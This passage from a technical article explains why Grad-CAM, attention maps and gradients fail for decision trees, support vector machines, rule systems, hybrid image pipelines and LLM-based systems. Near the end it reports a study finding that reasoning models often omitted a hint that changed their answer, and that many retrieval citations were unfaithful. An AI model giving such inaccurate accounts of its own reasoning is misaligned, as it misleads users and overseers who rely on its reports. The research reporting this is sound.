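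Applying a smooth function to the trees' output does not help either. Lenders often convert a raw score into a rank among all applicants, which they can do with a nearly smooth curve. By the chain rule, the gradient of the rank is the slope of that curve times the gradient of the raw score. The raw score's gradient is zero, so the rank's gradient is too. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) discuss boosted trees with and without such a conversion in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, and conclude that Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method for neural networks, applies to neither.

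Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a model's scores for two inputs. It averages the gradient for each feature along the straight line between the inputs and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. For a smooth model, the results add up to the change in the score. Between incomes of 31 and 29, the average gradient of the lender's tree is 0, so the method attributes −2 × 0 = 0 to income, although the score falls by 0.6. Merrill and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold credit models, propose an extension that also accounts for jumps in the score.

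If an engineer averages the tree's score with a neural network's, the combined score has a non-zero gradient, but all of it comes from the network. A heatmap or bar chart based on this gradient would look normal but leave out the tree's half of the score.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) goes further and argues that the jumps make tree models unsuitable for credit decisions. Two almost identical applicants can receive clearly different scores because a threshold lies between them, and according to the paper, there is no way to justify this to the one who is turned down. The paper acknowledges that the jumps may be small in large ensembles. The argument seems too strong. A cut-off at 30 is easy to state and easy for an applicant to check, whether or not it is fair. The paper's own example uses a smooth neural network, but applicants are declined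 if their predicted risk of default exceeds 25%, so two nearly identical applicants can still receive different decisions.

### Running a tree on neural network software

Hummingbird, the compiler that Nakandala and colleagues built, translates trees and other older models into the operations that neural network software uses. One of its strategies turns a tree into three matrix multiplications with two comparisons between them. For the applicant who earns 31, the calculation runs as follows:

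1. Multiply her features by a table that picks out the feature each question asks about. This gives 31.
2. Compare the result with the threshold. "31 is less than 30" is false, which counts as 0.
3. Multiply the answers by a table with an entry of 1 for each leaf to the left of a question and −1 for each leaf to the right. Both leaves get 0.
4. Compare these totals with the total that a case on each leaf's own path would have, which is 1 for the left leaf and 0 for the right. Only the right leaf matches, so the leaves get 0 and 1.
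5. Multiply by the leaves' scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and add up the results. This gives 0.8.

Hummingbird translates a tree into operations that include multiplications and comparisons. The multiplications have ordinary gradients, but the comparisons have the same flat steps as the original tree. Because the translation computes the same function as the tree, it has the same gradient wherever one exists. Hummingbird is designed for speed, and its developers report that some complete pipelines ran up to 1,200 times faster than in existing software.

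The compiled forest is a neural network module in PyTorch's terms, and a program can record its intermediate tables of numbers. Grad-CAM still does not suit it, because those tables have one entry per question or per leaf, with no arrangement that matches a picture.

The gradient returned for such a model may depend on the software library. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* states that automatic gradients are valid only if every elementary operation is differentiable. A forum thread, *How to use mark_non_differentiable*, gives comparison as an example of a non-differentiable operation, so PyTorch may return no gradient for a compiled tree where JAX would return zeros. An error message would be better than zeros because it would stop the engineer from continuing. Zeros pass through the rest of the Grad-CAM formula and produce a blank map, which a reader could take to mean that no part of the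 input mattered.

### Smoothing the thresholds

Engineers can get non-zero gradients by replacing each threshold with an S-shaped curve. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, present two software libraries that do this for comparisons, sorting and many other operations. For the lender's tree, the smoothed score is

score = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(income − 30)/τ))

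The number τ sets the width of the curve. As τ shrinks towards zero, the smoothed score approaches the original one.

| Model | Score at 31 | Gradient at 31 | Fall in score from 31 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.800 | 0 | 0.600 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.0003 | 0.600 |
| τ = 1 | 0.639 | 0.118 | 0.277 |
| τ = 5 | 0.530 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

With a small τ, the smoothed model behaves like the tree, but its gradient is almost zero. A larger τ gives a clear gradient, but the smoothed model then scores this applicant differently from the tree. Paulus and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness to the original function and informative gradients. The gradient also depends on the units of income. If the lender recorded income in single units instead of thousands and left τ at 1, the gradient at 31,000 would be almost zero, although the tree's decisions would be the same.

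Straight-through estimation computes the score with the original tree and the gradient with the smoothed one, so the program reports a score of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.118. This does not remove the trade-off, because the gradient is still that of the smoothed tree. The gradient can also depend on where the programmer applies the method. Suppose the lender requires both an income of 30 and two years in the same job, and an applicant fails both tests. If the programmer applies the method to each test separately, the gradient for income is multiplied by the hard result of the job test, and the gradient for the job by the hard result of the income test. Both results are 0, so both gradients are 0. If the programmer applies it to the two tests as one function, neither gradient is 0.

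Smoothing works well for training, its intended purpose. In *Making Classical Machine Learning Pipelines Differentiable*, Yu, Amizadeh and colleagues (2019) turn a whole tree into a network with two hidden layers, one with a unit for each question and one with a unit for each leaf. They then train the network further to make it more accurate. Their four settings range from changing only the scores at the leaves to letting training change the entire structure of the decisions. A gradient from the trained network may explain that network well. If the lender still decides with the original tree, however, the network is a surrogate model, and someone has to show that the two agree on the case in question.

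### Support vector machines

A support vector machine with a smooth kernel needs no such repair. With the most common kernel of this kind, the radial basis function, it scores a new case x as

f(x) = b + Σᵢ cᵢ × exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here the xᵢ are the stored training cases, each cᵢ is a learned coefficient, positive for one class and negative for the other, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This function is smooth everywhere, with the gradient

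∇f(x) = 2γ Σᵢ cᵢ × (xᵢ − x) × exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The score rises as the new case moves towards stored cases of the positive class and away from the others, and nearby cases affect it more.

Suppose the skin clinic's machine uses two measurements, border irregularity and darkness. It has stored one melanoma at (1, 1) with a coefficient of 1 and one harmless mole at (0, 1) with a coefficient of −1, and γ is 1. A new mole at (0.5, 1) is equally far from both. The gradient there is about 1.56 for irregularity and 0 for darkness. This is a sensible local explanation: a more irregular border would push the score towards melanoma, and a small change in darkness would make no difference. Merrill and colleagues accordingly classify models built on radial basis functions as continuous, along with neural networks and separately from trees.

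The gradient must be taken from the score f. The final diagnosis depends only on whether f is above or below zero, so it is flat on either side of that threshold, like a tree's output. A support vector machine has a smooth score before this step, which a tree lacks. The gradient can also become very small when a case lies far from every stored case. With γ = 1, the similarity to a stored case at a distance of 3 is e^−9, or about 0.0001.

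If a kernel machine takes the pixels of an image as input, its gradient has one value per pixel and can be drawn as a heatmap. This heatmap is not Grad-CAM, because the machine has no feature maps to weight. Between the pixels and the score, it computes one similarity for each stored case, and these similarities have no positions in the image. Researchers have rewritten kernel machines as equivalent networks to explain them, a step called neuralisation, but the units of those networks do not form an image grid either.

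Yu and colleagues translate a linear support vector machine into a single network layer with one output. The gradient of that output is the list of weights, which is the same for every case. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score.

### An image as its own feature map

One could apply Grad-CAM to such a machine by treating the image itself as the missing feature map, since its pixels form a grid and the score has a gradient at each pixel. For a greyscale image, the formula then gives a useless result, whatever the model has learned.

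Let x(i, j) be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let Z be the number of pixels. With only one feature map there is only one weight:

α = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂x(i, j)

The map is the positive part of α × x(i, j). There are two cases:

- If α is positive, every value is the pixel's own brightness times the same number. Rescaling removes that number, because dividing αx(i, j) by the largest value, α × max(x), leaves x(i, j)/max(x). The heatmap is a copy of the image.
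- If α is zero or negative, no value is above zero, and the heatmap is blank.

For an image with brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, an α of 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing by the largest value, 0.5, restores the original values. An α of 3 gives the same map, and an α of −3 gives a blank one. The model therefore affects the map only through the sign of its average gradient. A model that relies heavily on every pixel can produce a blank map if its gradients are positive in one half of the image and negative in the other, because the gradients can cancel out. For a tree or a forest, α is zero wherever the gradient exists, so the map is blank.

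*A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques applied on Biomedical use case* (2021) notes that rescaling and colouring are routine, so a coloured copy of the input image would not look unusual. If tumours appear bright on a brain scan, the copy would highlight the tumour and look like an excellent explanation, but on a photograph of a dark mole, it would highlight the healthy skin around the mole.

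The proof assumes that pixel values are never negative. If preprocessing subtracts the average brightness, a positive α highlights the pixels brighter than average and a negative α highlights the darker ones. The result is still part of the image or of its negative. A colour image has three feature maps, so the model can affect the Grad-CAM map only through three numbers, the weights on the red, green and blue channels. HiResCAM does not have this problem, because it multiplies each pixel by its own gradient. Applied to the input, it is the same as an existing, simple attribution method called gradient times input.

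### Kernel regression and attention over examples

Kernel regression predicts a number for a new case by averaging the known outcomes of earlier cases, with more weight on those that are more similar. If K measures similarity and yᵢ is the outcome of case i, then

prediction = Σᵢ wᵢ × yᵢ, where wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to one, like attention weights, and can even be identical to them. If K is the exponential of the scaled dot product of two cases, the formula is that of a single attention head, with the new case as the query, the earlier cases as the keys, and their outcomes as the values. So if attention weights were enough for an attention map, this non-neural method would have one.

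Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's recovery time as a weighted average of three earlier patients' times, which were 10, 20 and 40 days. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 days. These weights explain more than a transformer's attention weights in one respect, because the averaged values are the outcomes themselves and the average is the final prediction. Multiplying each weight by its outcome therefore gives that patient's exact share of the prediction.

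But although these weights are part of the system that makes the prediction, they apply to earlier patients, and a heatmap needs scores for parts of the new patient's scan or record. The weights are best shown as a list of similar patients. Belle and Papantonis call this explanation by example, and point out that it does not show which parts of an example influenced the model. The hospital would learn that the first patient had 60% of the weight, but not whether this was because of her age, her operation or her blood pressure.

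### Rules and the record of their use

A rule system can keep a record, or trace, of every rule it applied. Consider a lender with three rules:

- Rule 1: if income is below 30 and there is no guarantor, then the ability to repay is weak.
- Rule 2: if the applicant has missed two or more payments, then the payment record is poor.
- Rule 3: if the ability to repay is weak and the payment record is poor, then decline.

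An applicant has an income of 29, no guarantor and three missed payments. Rules 1 and 2 apply, and their conclusions trigger rule 3. These three steps are both the explanation and the whole computation, so the trace is faithful by construction, and nobody has to estimate how much each input counted. MYCIN, a system Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, could explain how it had reached a conclusion when asked, by listing the rules it had used.

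A heatmap would explain this decision less well than rule 1 does. It would have to give income and the guarantor separate scores, whereas the rule shows directly that both conditions are required and that failing either one would have stopped the rule from applying.

The trace does not explain why the lender chose 30 as the threshold. If the rules form an ordered list in which the first match decides, the trace must also include the earlier rules that failed, because those results were part of the decision. A complete trace can also be too long to read. Belle and Papantonis distinguish rule sets small enough for a person to work through, larger sets that are still readable one rule at a time, and sets so complicated that they can only be analyzed with mathematical tools.

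A path through a decision tree is a trace of the same kind. For the lender's tree, the path is one line, "income is at least 30". A forest of 500 trees with up to eight tests on each path has a trace of up to 4,000 results, which is perfectly faithful but too long to be of much use to an applicant.

In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes explained the networks using gradients and relevance propagation, and the forests by counting how often each feature appeared on the paths that a case took through the trees. On simulated data in which one feature determined the class, apart from some random errors, the counts ranked that feature first, but relevance propagation on the network had trouble doing so. When no feature was informative, the counts still favoured some features. Harris and Grzes suggest that this happens because a tree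 must always split on something.

### Whether "neural or not" is the right line

As these cases show, the label "non-neural" is a poor guide to whether a model has gradients. Yu and colleagues sort models by whether a mathematical formula or a step-by-step procedure describes their predictions, and remark that most machine learning models are of the differentiable, formula-like kind. Trees are an important exception.

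Neural networks can contain hard decisions too. Paulus and colleagues list rounding, comparison, indexing and picking the highest values among the operations that give zero gradients. A network that selects the most promising region of an image and classifies only that region contains such a step, so the gradient of its answer does not show why it chose the region. If the two-layer network of Yu and colleagues used hard steps instead of smooth curves, it would exactly copy a decision tree and have a zero gradient, yet still be a neural network by any ordinary definition.

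Some non-neural systems do have a suitable grid. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a pedestrian detector that measured the directions of edges in a grid of small cells and passed the measurements to a linear support vector machine. They displayed the measurements weighted by the machine's coefficients, which shows where in the picture the evidence for a pedestrian lay. This is close to HiResCAM, because each coefficient is the gradient of the score with respect to one measurement. Since the machine is linear, the weighted measurements add up to the score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM would be less suitable because it would average the coefficients across cells, and they differ from cell to cell.

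Some non-neural relatives of attention do assign weights to parts of the input. Non-local means, a method from the same year for removing noise from photographs, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of others whose surroundings look similar. A map of those weights shows which parts of the photograph went into the new pixel.

| System | Informative gradient | Internal grid that matches the image | Attention-like weights over parts of the input |
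|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, forests, boosted trees | No | No | No |
| Support vector machine with a smooth kernel | Yes | No | No |
| Kernel regression with a smooth kernel | Yes | No | No, over training cases |
| Rules with fixed thresholds | No | No | No |
| Linear support vector machine on a grid of edge measurements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convolutional network with only hard steps | No | Yes | No |

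A model's label is still a useful first warning, because nearly all the trees, kernel machines and rule systems in everyday use lack something that attention maps and Grad-CAM need. But an engineer has to check what the particular model computes, and a smooth gradient alone is not enough for either map.

### Published claims about purely non-neural models

A search of arXiv for papers that use Grad-CAM found none that claimed to explain a purely non-neural model with it. A single query is weak evidence that no such claim exists, and no similar search covered attention maps. The closest results all involve a convolutional network. For example, Omae and Takahashi draw maps for a support vector machine that is a layer inside such a network.

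Like DeepInsight, *VG-TIE* (2026) turns tables into images for a convolutional network. The tables contain medical measurements, a typical task for tree models. The Grad-CAM map for one patient with diabetes highlighted the number of pregnancies and a family history score, and the map for another highlighted blood pressure and body mass index. The network makes these predictions itself, so the maps concern the right model.

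*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) combines Grad-CAM with classical models in an unusual way, using the heatmaps as part of their input. The researchers draw malicious programs as images, make Grad-CAM heatmaps of them, and train classical models on features extracted from the heatmaps. The heatmaps show what the convolutional network responded to. Finding out which heatmap features the classical models used would require a separate method.

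## Pipelines that join a neural network to another kind of classifier

Many image classification systems combine the model types described so far. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a forest, boosted trees or a support vector machine classifies the image from that list. The network has feature maps and gradients, so an engineer can always get a heatmap from it. How much the heatmap reveals about the classification depends on the steps between the feature maps and the classification.

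### Where the gradient path breaks

A typical hybrid pipeline works as follows:

1. A convolutional network processes the image, and the program averages each of its last feature maps to a single number.
2. The program may add hand-made features, which are measurements of colour, texture or shape that fixed formulas compute from the image.
3. It rescales all the numbers to comparable ranges and joins them into one list.
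4. A classifier, trained separately on such lists, gives the diagnosis.

Engineers build these systems because they can be more accurate, especially with few training images. Omae and Takahashi cite a study of cocoa beans in which adding a support vector machine to a convolutional network raised accuracy from 95.64% to 98.32%.

Grad-CAM has to work backwards from the diagnosis to the feature maps, and three things can prevent this:

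- **The software.** The network runs in a program that records each operation so that it can compute gradients. The classifier often runs in a different program, which receives only the finished numbers. An engineer can repair this break by rebuilding the classifier in the first program or by working out its derivatives by hand.
- **The classifier.** The gradient of a tree is zero almost everywhere, and rebuilding the tree in other software does not change that.
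- **The hand-made features.** These never pass through the feature maps. Many of them also have no useful gradient with respect to the pixels. Local binary patterns, a common texture measure, record only whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as the pixel itself. If the pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbour 120, a small change to either leaves the record the same.

Standard Grad-CAM does not work on the skin cancer system built by Alshmrani and colleagues because its random forest classifier has no usable gradient. They attribute the failure to the classifier receiving a static, flattened list of numbers. That does interrupt the gradient in their software, but the averaging and rescaling that produce the list are differentiable. An engineer could therefore restore the gradient for the support vector machine and small neural network they also tried as classifiers,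 but not for the random forest.

### A heatmap from an auxiliary network

The skin cancer system uses a public collection of 25,331 close-up images in eight classes. It crops each image to the lesion and joins 1,280 averages from MobileNetV2 with 96 hand-crafted features, 80 for texture and 16 for colour. To draw heatmaps, Alshmrani and colleagues added a new fully connected layer to MobileNetV2, fine-tuned this auxiliary network on the same collection, and ran ordinary Grad-CAM on the auxiliary network.

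Grad-CAM suits the auxiliary network well, and the map is exact if the new layer directly follows global average pooling. However, the forest does not use the score that the map explains.

Suppose the network has only two channels, each with a 2 by 2 grid. The border channel is 4 in the top left cell, the colour channel is 4 in the bottom right cell, and all other cells are zero, so each channel's average is 1. The auxiliary network's melanoma score is 3 times the border average plus 0.2 times the colour average. The deciding model is a single decision tree, which diagnoses melanoma if the colour average is above 0.5.

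| Change | Auxiliary network's score | Tree's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | Melanoma |
| Border channel set to zero | 0.2 | Melanoma |
| Colour channel set to zero | 3.0 | Harmless mole |

The heatmap is 15 times as strong in the top left cell as in the bottom right one, but only the bottom right cell affects the diagnosis. Both models receive the same two numbers, and the heatmap is correct for the auxiliary network.

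The two models may well rely on some of the same features, since both learn from the same labels and a feature that separates the classes well is useful to both. But many of the 1,280 averages probably carry similar information, so the models may rely on different ones.

The auxiliary map is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If it highlighted hairs or ruler marks, we would have good reason to distrust the features and any classifier trained on them. A map that highlights only the lesion is weaker evidence that the forest can be trusted, because the forest could still rely on a channel to which the new layer gives little weight.

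Both uses assume that the auxiliary network has the same feature maps as the network that supplies the forest's features. Fine-tuning can change the convolutional layers, and the paper does not specify whether those layers stayed fixed. If they changed, the map shows features that the forest never received. An engineer can avoid this by training only the new layer.

Alshmrani and colleagues concede that the maps do not interpret the forest's decision, but they claim that the maps verify that its input features come from biologically plausible regions. Their figure has one row for each of four diagnoses, and they write that the model correctly disregarded the normal skin around a melanoma. But when they left out the step that crops images to the lesion, the system's accuracy fell from 94.70% to 89.87%, which they attribute to features that pick up background skin. The maps may be right for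 the images shown, but the features evidently do not exclude healthy skin in general.

The network and the forest also give different diagnoses for some images. The test set contains 48 images of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. MobileNetV2 with its own classifier classified 14 of them correctly, and the forest with the combined features classified 33 correctly. For at least 19 images, the forest was right and the network was wrong. This network may not be identical to the auxiliary one, but the same problem can arise there. When it does, a heatmap for the network's answer would explain a different diagnosis from the one displayed, while a heatmap for dermatofibroma would show evidence for a diagnosis the network did not give.

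The map also leaves out the 96 hand-made features. They make up only 7% of the list, but a forest that used only these features reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for MobileNetV2 alone and 94.7% for the combination. The hand-made features can therefore support most diagnoses by themselves, so the missing part may not be minor. These figures don't measure how much the combined forest relies on them, because it could get much of the same information from the network's features.

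An engineer could explain the forest's decision more closely in two steps. A method designed for trees, such as TreeSHAP, can give each of the 1,376 numbers a share of the forest's output. The engineer can then divide the share of each channel's average among the cells of its feature map, in proportion to their values. In the example above, the colour channel would receive the whole share, and the resulting map would highlight the bottom right cell. This division is a convention, because the trees receive only the average. The 96 hand-made features would still need a separate list.

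Alshmrani and colleagues plan to combine convolutional networks with vision transformers and use Grad-CAM to show which regions most influenced the hybrid model's classification. That could work if the model ends in a differentiable classifier, but a model ending in a forest would face the obstacle they describe in the same paper.

### Studies that explain each part separately

Nhlapho, Obaido and Esenogho (2026), in *A Hybrid Swin Transformer and Texture Feature Framework for Histopathological Classification*, look for paratuberculosis, a chronic intestinal infection of cattle and other ruminants, in 349 tissue images. A small Swin Transformer turns each image into 768 numbers, fixed formulas add 38 texture features, and 300 boosted trees use both groups of features to classify the image. Nhlapho et al. also test the transformer with its own classifier and the trees with only one of the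 two groups of features.

They used Grad-CAM only for the transformer with its own classifier. For the trees they measured gain, which is how much the splits on a feature improved the model's fit during training. The same transformer supplies the 768 numbers to the trees, so the heatmaps at least show features that the trees receive. But the transformer's classifier determines how much each feature counts in the map, and the trees may weight the features quite differently.

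Neither the heatmap nor the gain scores explain a single diagnosis by the hybrid system, because the heatmap comes from another classifier and gain describes the trees' behaviour over the whole training set. Knowing that feature 412 of the 768 has a high gain would also be of little use to a veterinarian, so Nhlapho and colleagues add up the gains for each group of features. They warn that a high total does not prove that a group improves the predictions.

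In this case the trees may be unnecessary. The study reports the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random infected sample above a random healthy one:

| Model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Transformer with its own classifier | 0.979 |
| Trees with the transformer's numbers | 0.977 |
| Trees with the transformer's numbers and texture features | 0.977 |
| Trees with texture features only | 0.934 |

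The top three results differ by far less than each varies between test rounds. A laboratory could therefore use the transformer alone, and Grad-CAM would then at least describe the model that makes the decision. The skin clinic's choice is harder because its combined system was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the network alone.

Moldovanu, Cocu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision-Level Fusion of CNN-Based Deep and Handcrafted Features*, join the two kinds of model at a later stage. A convolutional network and a tree model each estimate the probability that an image of colon tissue shows cancer, and the system takes a weighted average:

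P = αN + (1 − α)F

Here N is the network's probability, F is the tree model's, and α is the network's share, which worked best at 0.5. The tree model uses three hand-made features: entropy (how varied the brightness values are), an index of how unequal those values are, and how far the pixels spread from their centre. The best combination, a ResNet with a random forest, reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the network alone.

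Moldovanu and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the networks and SHAP to the tree models, and do not explain the combined probability. Running Grad-CAM on the combined probability would not fill this gap, because the whole gradient of such an average comes from the network. Here that would be true even if a smooth classifier replaced the trees. Its inputs would still come straight from the image, so F would not depend on the network's feature maps A, and the gradient is

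∂P/∂A = α × ∂N/∂A

Rescaling removes α, so the result is identical to a heatmap for the network's probability alone.

Suppose the network gives a 40% probability of cancer and the forest gives 90%. With α at 0.5, the system reports 65%, with 20 points from the network and 45 from the forest. The forest's output changed the result from benign to cancer, but the heatmap shows only the regions that contributed to the network's output.

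A weighted average is, however, easier to explain than a forest that mixes both kinds of feature, because the system could display both probabilities. SHAP values also carry over exactly. If the forest has a weight of 0.5 and entropy adds 0.30 to its probability, entropy adds 0.15 to the combined probability. Grad-CAM values cannot be converted into contributions to the combined probability in this way, so they cannot be put on a common scale with the SHAP values.

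Roy and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to a combined system that ends in a random forest. Any heatmap must come from a score other than the forest's, and readers need to know which one.

| Study | What decides | Model behind the heatmap | What the heatmap leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshmrani and colleagues | Forest | Auxiliary network with a new last layer | The forest and 96 hand-made features |
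| Nhlapho and colleagues | Boosted trees, in the hybrid version | Transformer with its own classifier | The trees and 38 texture features |
| Moldovanu and colleagues | Average of a network and a tree model | The network | The tree model and its three features |
| Omae and Takahashi | Support vector machine | The same support vector machine | No separate features |

### Derivatives through a support vector machine

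Omae and Takahashi restore the gradient path in pipelines that end in a support vector machine. They add four fully connected layers to VGG-16, use principal component analysis to reduce the second added layer's 30 outputs to three values, and classify those values with a support vector machine.

Let q be the 30 numbers, u their averages over the training images, and V the table of weights found by principal component analysis. The three components are p = Vᵀ(q − u). If a is the support vector machine's score before it becomes a yes-or-no answer, the chain rule gives

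∂a/∂A = ∂a/∂p × ∂p/∂q × ∂q/∂A

The first factor is the gradient of the support vector machine's score, which exists for both of the kernels tested. The middle factor is Vᵀ, and the last is the network's ordinary gradient. Suppose a component gives the first number in q a weight of 0.8, and a linear support vector machine multiplies this component by −2. The component then contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 to the gradient of the score with respect to that number.

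SVM-Grad-CAM uses these gradients to weight the feature maps and then continues like ordinary Grad-CAM. PCA-Grad-CAM explains a single principal component instead of the final score. A higher component value is no better or worse than a lower one, so the method draws one map of the regions that raise the value and another of the regions that lower it. In a model trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, areas of sky lowered the first component and aeroplanes raised the second.

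Omae and Takahashi point out that automatic differentiation would give the same gradients if an engineer rebuilt the whole pipeline in one program. The written formulas have the advantage of working with a support vector machine from a standard library. They also show that with a linear kernel, ∂a/∂p is the same for every image, so the maps differ between images only because of the network.

With a radial basis function kernel, the effect of a stored training case on the gradient depends on its distance r from the new image:

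E(r) = 2γr × e^(−γr²)

For γ = 1, the effect is 0 at distance 0, peaks at about 0.86 at distance 0.71, and falls to 0.0007 at distance 3. The map shows what would change the score, which is not always what produced it, so a stored case that matches the new image exactly has maximum similarity but no effect on the map.

Omae and Takahashi tested the maps on six sets of images. They used the deletion test, in which a lower result is better, and an insertion test, which restores an image's pixels in order of heat and records how quickly the score rises. A higher insertion result is better. They compared each map with a random pixel order. The table gives median results for the radial basis function kernel.

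| Images | Insertion, map | Insertion, random | Deletion, map | Deletion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.518 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.353 |
| Clothing | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.599 |
| Blood cells | 0.591 | 0.432 | 0.437 | 0.464 |
| Ten kinds of object | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.278 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| Dogs and cats | 0.678 | 0.563 | 0.476 | 0.586 |

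All of these differences were statistically significant, as were those for the linear kernel. The maps of single components did less well. All eight that Omae and Takahashi tested beat the random order on insertion, but three (one for the ten kinds of object and both for chest X-rays) did not differ significantly from it on deletion. They suggest that these maps highlight regions that are enough to produce the component's value, but probably not the only ones that matter.

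A random order is a weak baseline, since almost any map that falls on the object should beat it. An ordinary Grad-CAM map from the network's own classifier would be a more useful baseline, because an engineer would otherwise use that. Omae and Takahashi show the two kinds of map side by side and find them similar in many cases, but clearly different for trousers and for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They did not test which map better predicts changes in the support vector machine's score. SVM-Grad-CAM is the right choice in principle because it starts from that score, but these results do not show how much it gains in practice.

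Averaging gradients also causes problems here, because several layers lie between the feature maps and the score. The same derivatives would work in HiResCAM, and Omae and Takahashi plan to investigate this.

### Why the repair fails for a forest

Omae and Takahashi hope to extend their approach to other classifiers, but the method would need some change to work with a forest. If a tree replaces the support vector machine in the example above, the gradient becomes 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the heatmap is blank however informative the other factors are. The engineer would need a smoothed tree or a method that doesn't use gradients.

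Replacing the skin clinic's forest with a support vector machine would restore only part of the path. The score would have a gradient for all 1,376 numbers. For channel k, the gradient at each of the 49 cells would be

∂a/∂Aₖ(i, j) = gₖ / (49 × σₖ)

where gₖ is the support vector machine's gradient for that channel's rescaled average and σₖ is the standard deviation used for rescaling. This would give a proper heatmap of the network's contribution, but it would still leave out the 96 hand-made features, which have no feature maps on which to draw their gradients.

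### Systems built around a language model

Language models often work inside larger systems, which raises the same question of whether an explanation of the network covers the whole system. A retrieval program searches a collection of documents and copies the best matches into the model's input. The model can write a tool call, which is a request that another program carries out. Rules may check or replace the model's answer.

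Consider an insurer's assistant. A customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe.

1. A search program ranks 10,000 passages and passes the top three to the language model.
2. The model asks a database for the value of the damage and receives the figure 6,200.
3. It drafts a reply that the claim is covered.
4. A rule refers all claims above 5,000 to an employee and replaces the draft with a standard message.

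Suppose the passage that excludes old pipes came fourth in the search, so the model never received it. The draft is wrong because that passage is missing, but an attention map can't show this, because it only assigns weights to text the model received. The map may show that the model used the figure 6,200, but not how the database produced it. The customer also never sees the text that the map explains, because the rule produced the message she received.

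The attention weights in this example correspond to tokens as well as they do in any other transformer, but they do not cover the steps that determined the outcome. Gradients do not cover those steps either, because keeping the top three passages and choosing the words of a tool call are both hard selections, like a threshold in a tree.

A log is more useful for these steps. It can list the search terms, the passages with their ranks, the tool calls and their results, and the rules that applied. Like the trace of a rule system, it records what happened. An investigator could see from it that the exclusion came fourth, but not why the model wrote that draft from the text it had, so an attribution method might still be useful for that step.

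A system that calls the model repeatedly also produces too many maps to inspect. The LLaMA model with 672 attention maps per input would produce 26,880 over 40 calls, and none would show how one call led to the next.

Many retrieval systems add citations to their answers, and readers may take these as a record of what the model used. Jonas Wallat and colleagues (2025) distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. A model can write something it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. A reader who checked the citation would find that it supports the answer, and would have no way to tell that the model hadn't relied on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

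### Models with hidden internals

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output. For language models, the output is usually text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next words. The attention weights, feature maps and gradients may exist on the company's computers, but a user who can't read them can't calculate an attention map or a Grad-CAM map.

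Even a downloaded model may not have its attention weights ready to display. FlashAttention, a widely used method from 2022, saves memory by computing attention in small blocks without ever storing the full table of weights. To draw a map, an engineer has to switch to a slower calculation or recompute the weights.

Someone without access might run the same text through an open model and display its attention instead. This resembles the skin clinic's use of an auxiliary network, but the connection is weaker, because the forest at least received numbers from a network of the same design. Two language models can give the same answer for different reasons, so matching answers don't make one model's attention map an explanation of the other.

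A user could also ask the hidden model to mark the words that decided its answer. If a program then colours those words, the result may look exactly like an attention map, but it is generated text, and no formula connects it to the weights. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related kind of self-report, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They added hints to test questions and selected cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the study did not test highlighted words, but it shows that a model's account of its answer can omit a decisive part of the input.

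Some diagnostic services return a heatmap with the result. The hospital then depends on the supplier's documentation to learn which model and target score produced the heatmap. The hospital can still test the service by covering parts of an image and checking whether the diagnosis changes, because that requires only inputs and outputs.

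## Methods that fit non-neural systems and their limits

Occlusion means covering part of an input and measuring how the output changes. It works on any system that can be run repeatedly, including a forest, a set of rules or a whole pipeline. At the skin clinic, an engineer could put a grey square over one patch of the photograph, rerun the network, the hand-made measurements and the forest, and record how far the melanoma probability falls. Repeating this for every patch gives a heatmap that does depend on the forest. Each value is the effect of replacing a patch with a grey square. This differs slightly from the patch's importance, because the square's own edges and colour can change the texture and colour measurements.

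### Occlusion, permutation importance and LIME

A small decision tree shows how the methods differ. A lender gives applicants with an income below 30 (in thousands) a score of 0.2. Other applicants score 0.8 if they have missed fewer than two payments and 0.4 otherwise. The lender approves applicants who score above 0.5. Past applicants earned either 20 or 50 and had missed either no payments or three, and all four combinations were equally common. A new applicant earns 31 and has missed no payments, so she scores 0.8. The gradient is zero for both features, as in the simpler credit rule.

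To apply occlusion to a table, an engineer replaces one value with a stand-in and runs the model again. A common stand-in is the average, here 35 for income and 1.5 for missed payments. Neither replacement moves the applicant to a different leaf, so both features get an occlusion score of 0, just as with the gradient. But replacing her income with 20 lowers the model's output by 0.6, and replacing her missed payments with 3 lowers it by 0.4. An occlusion score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the stand-in.

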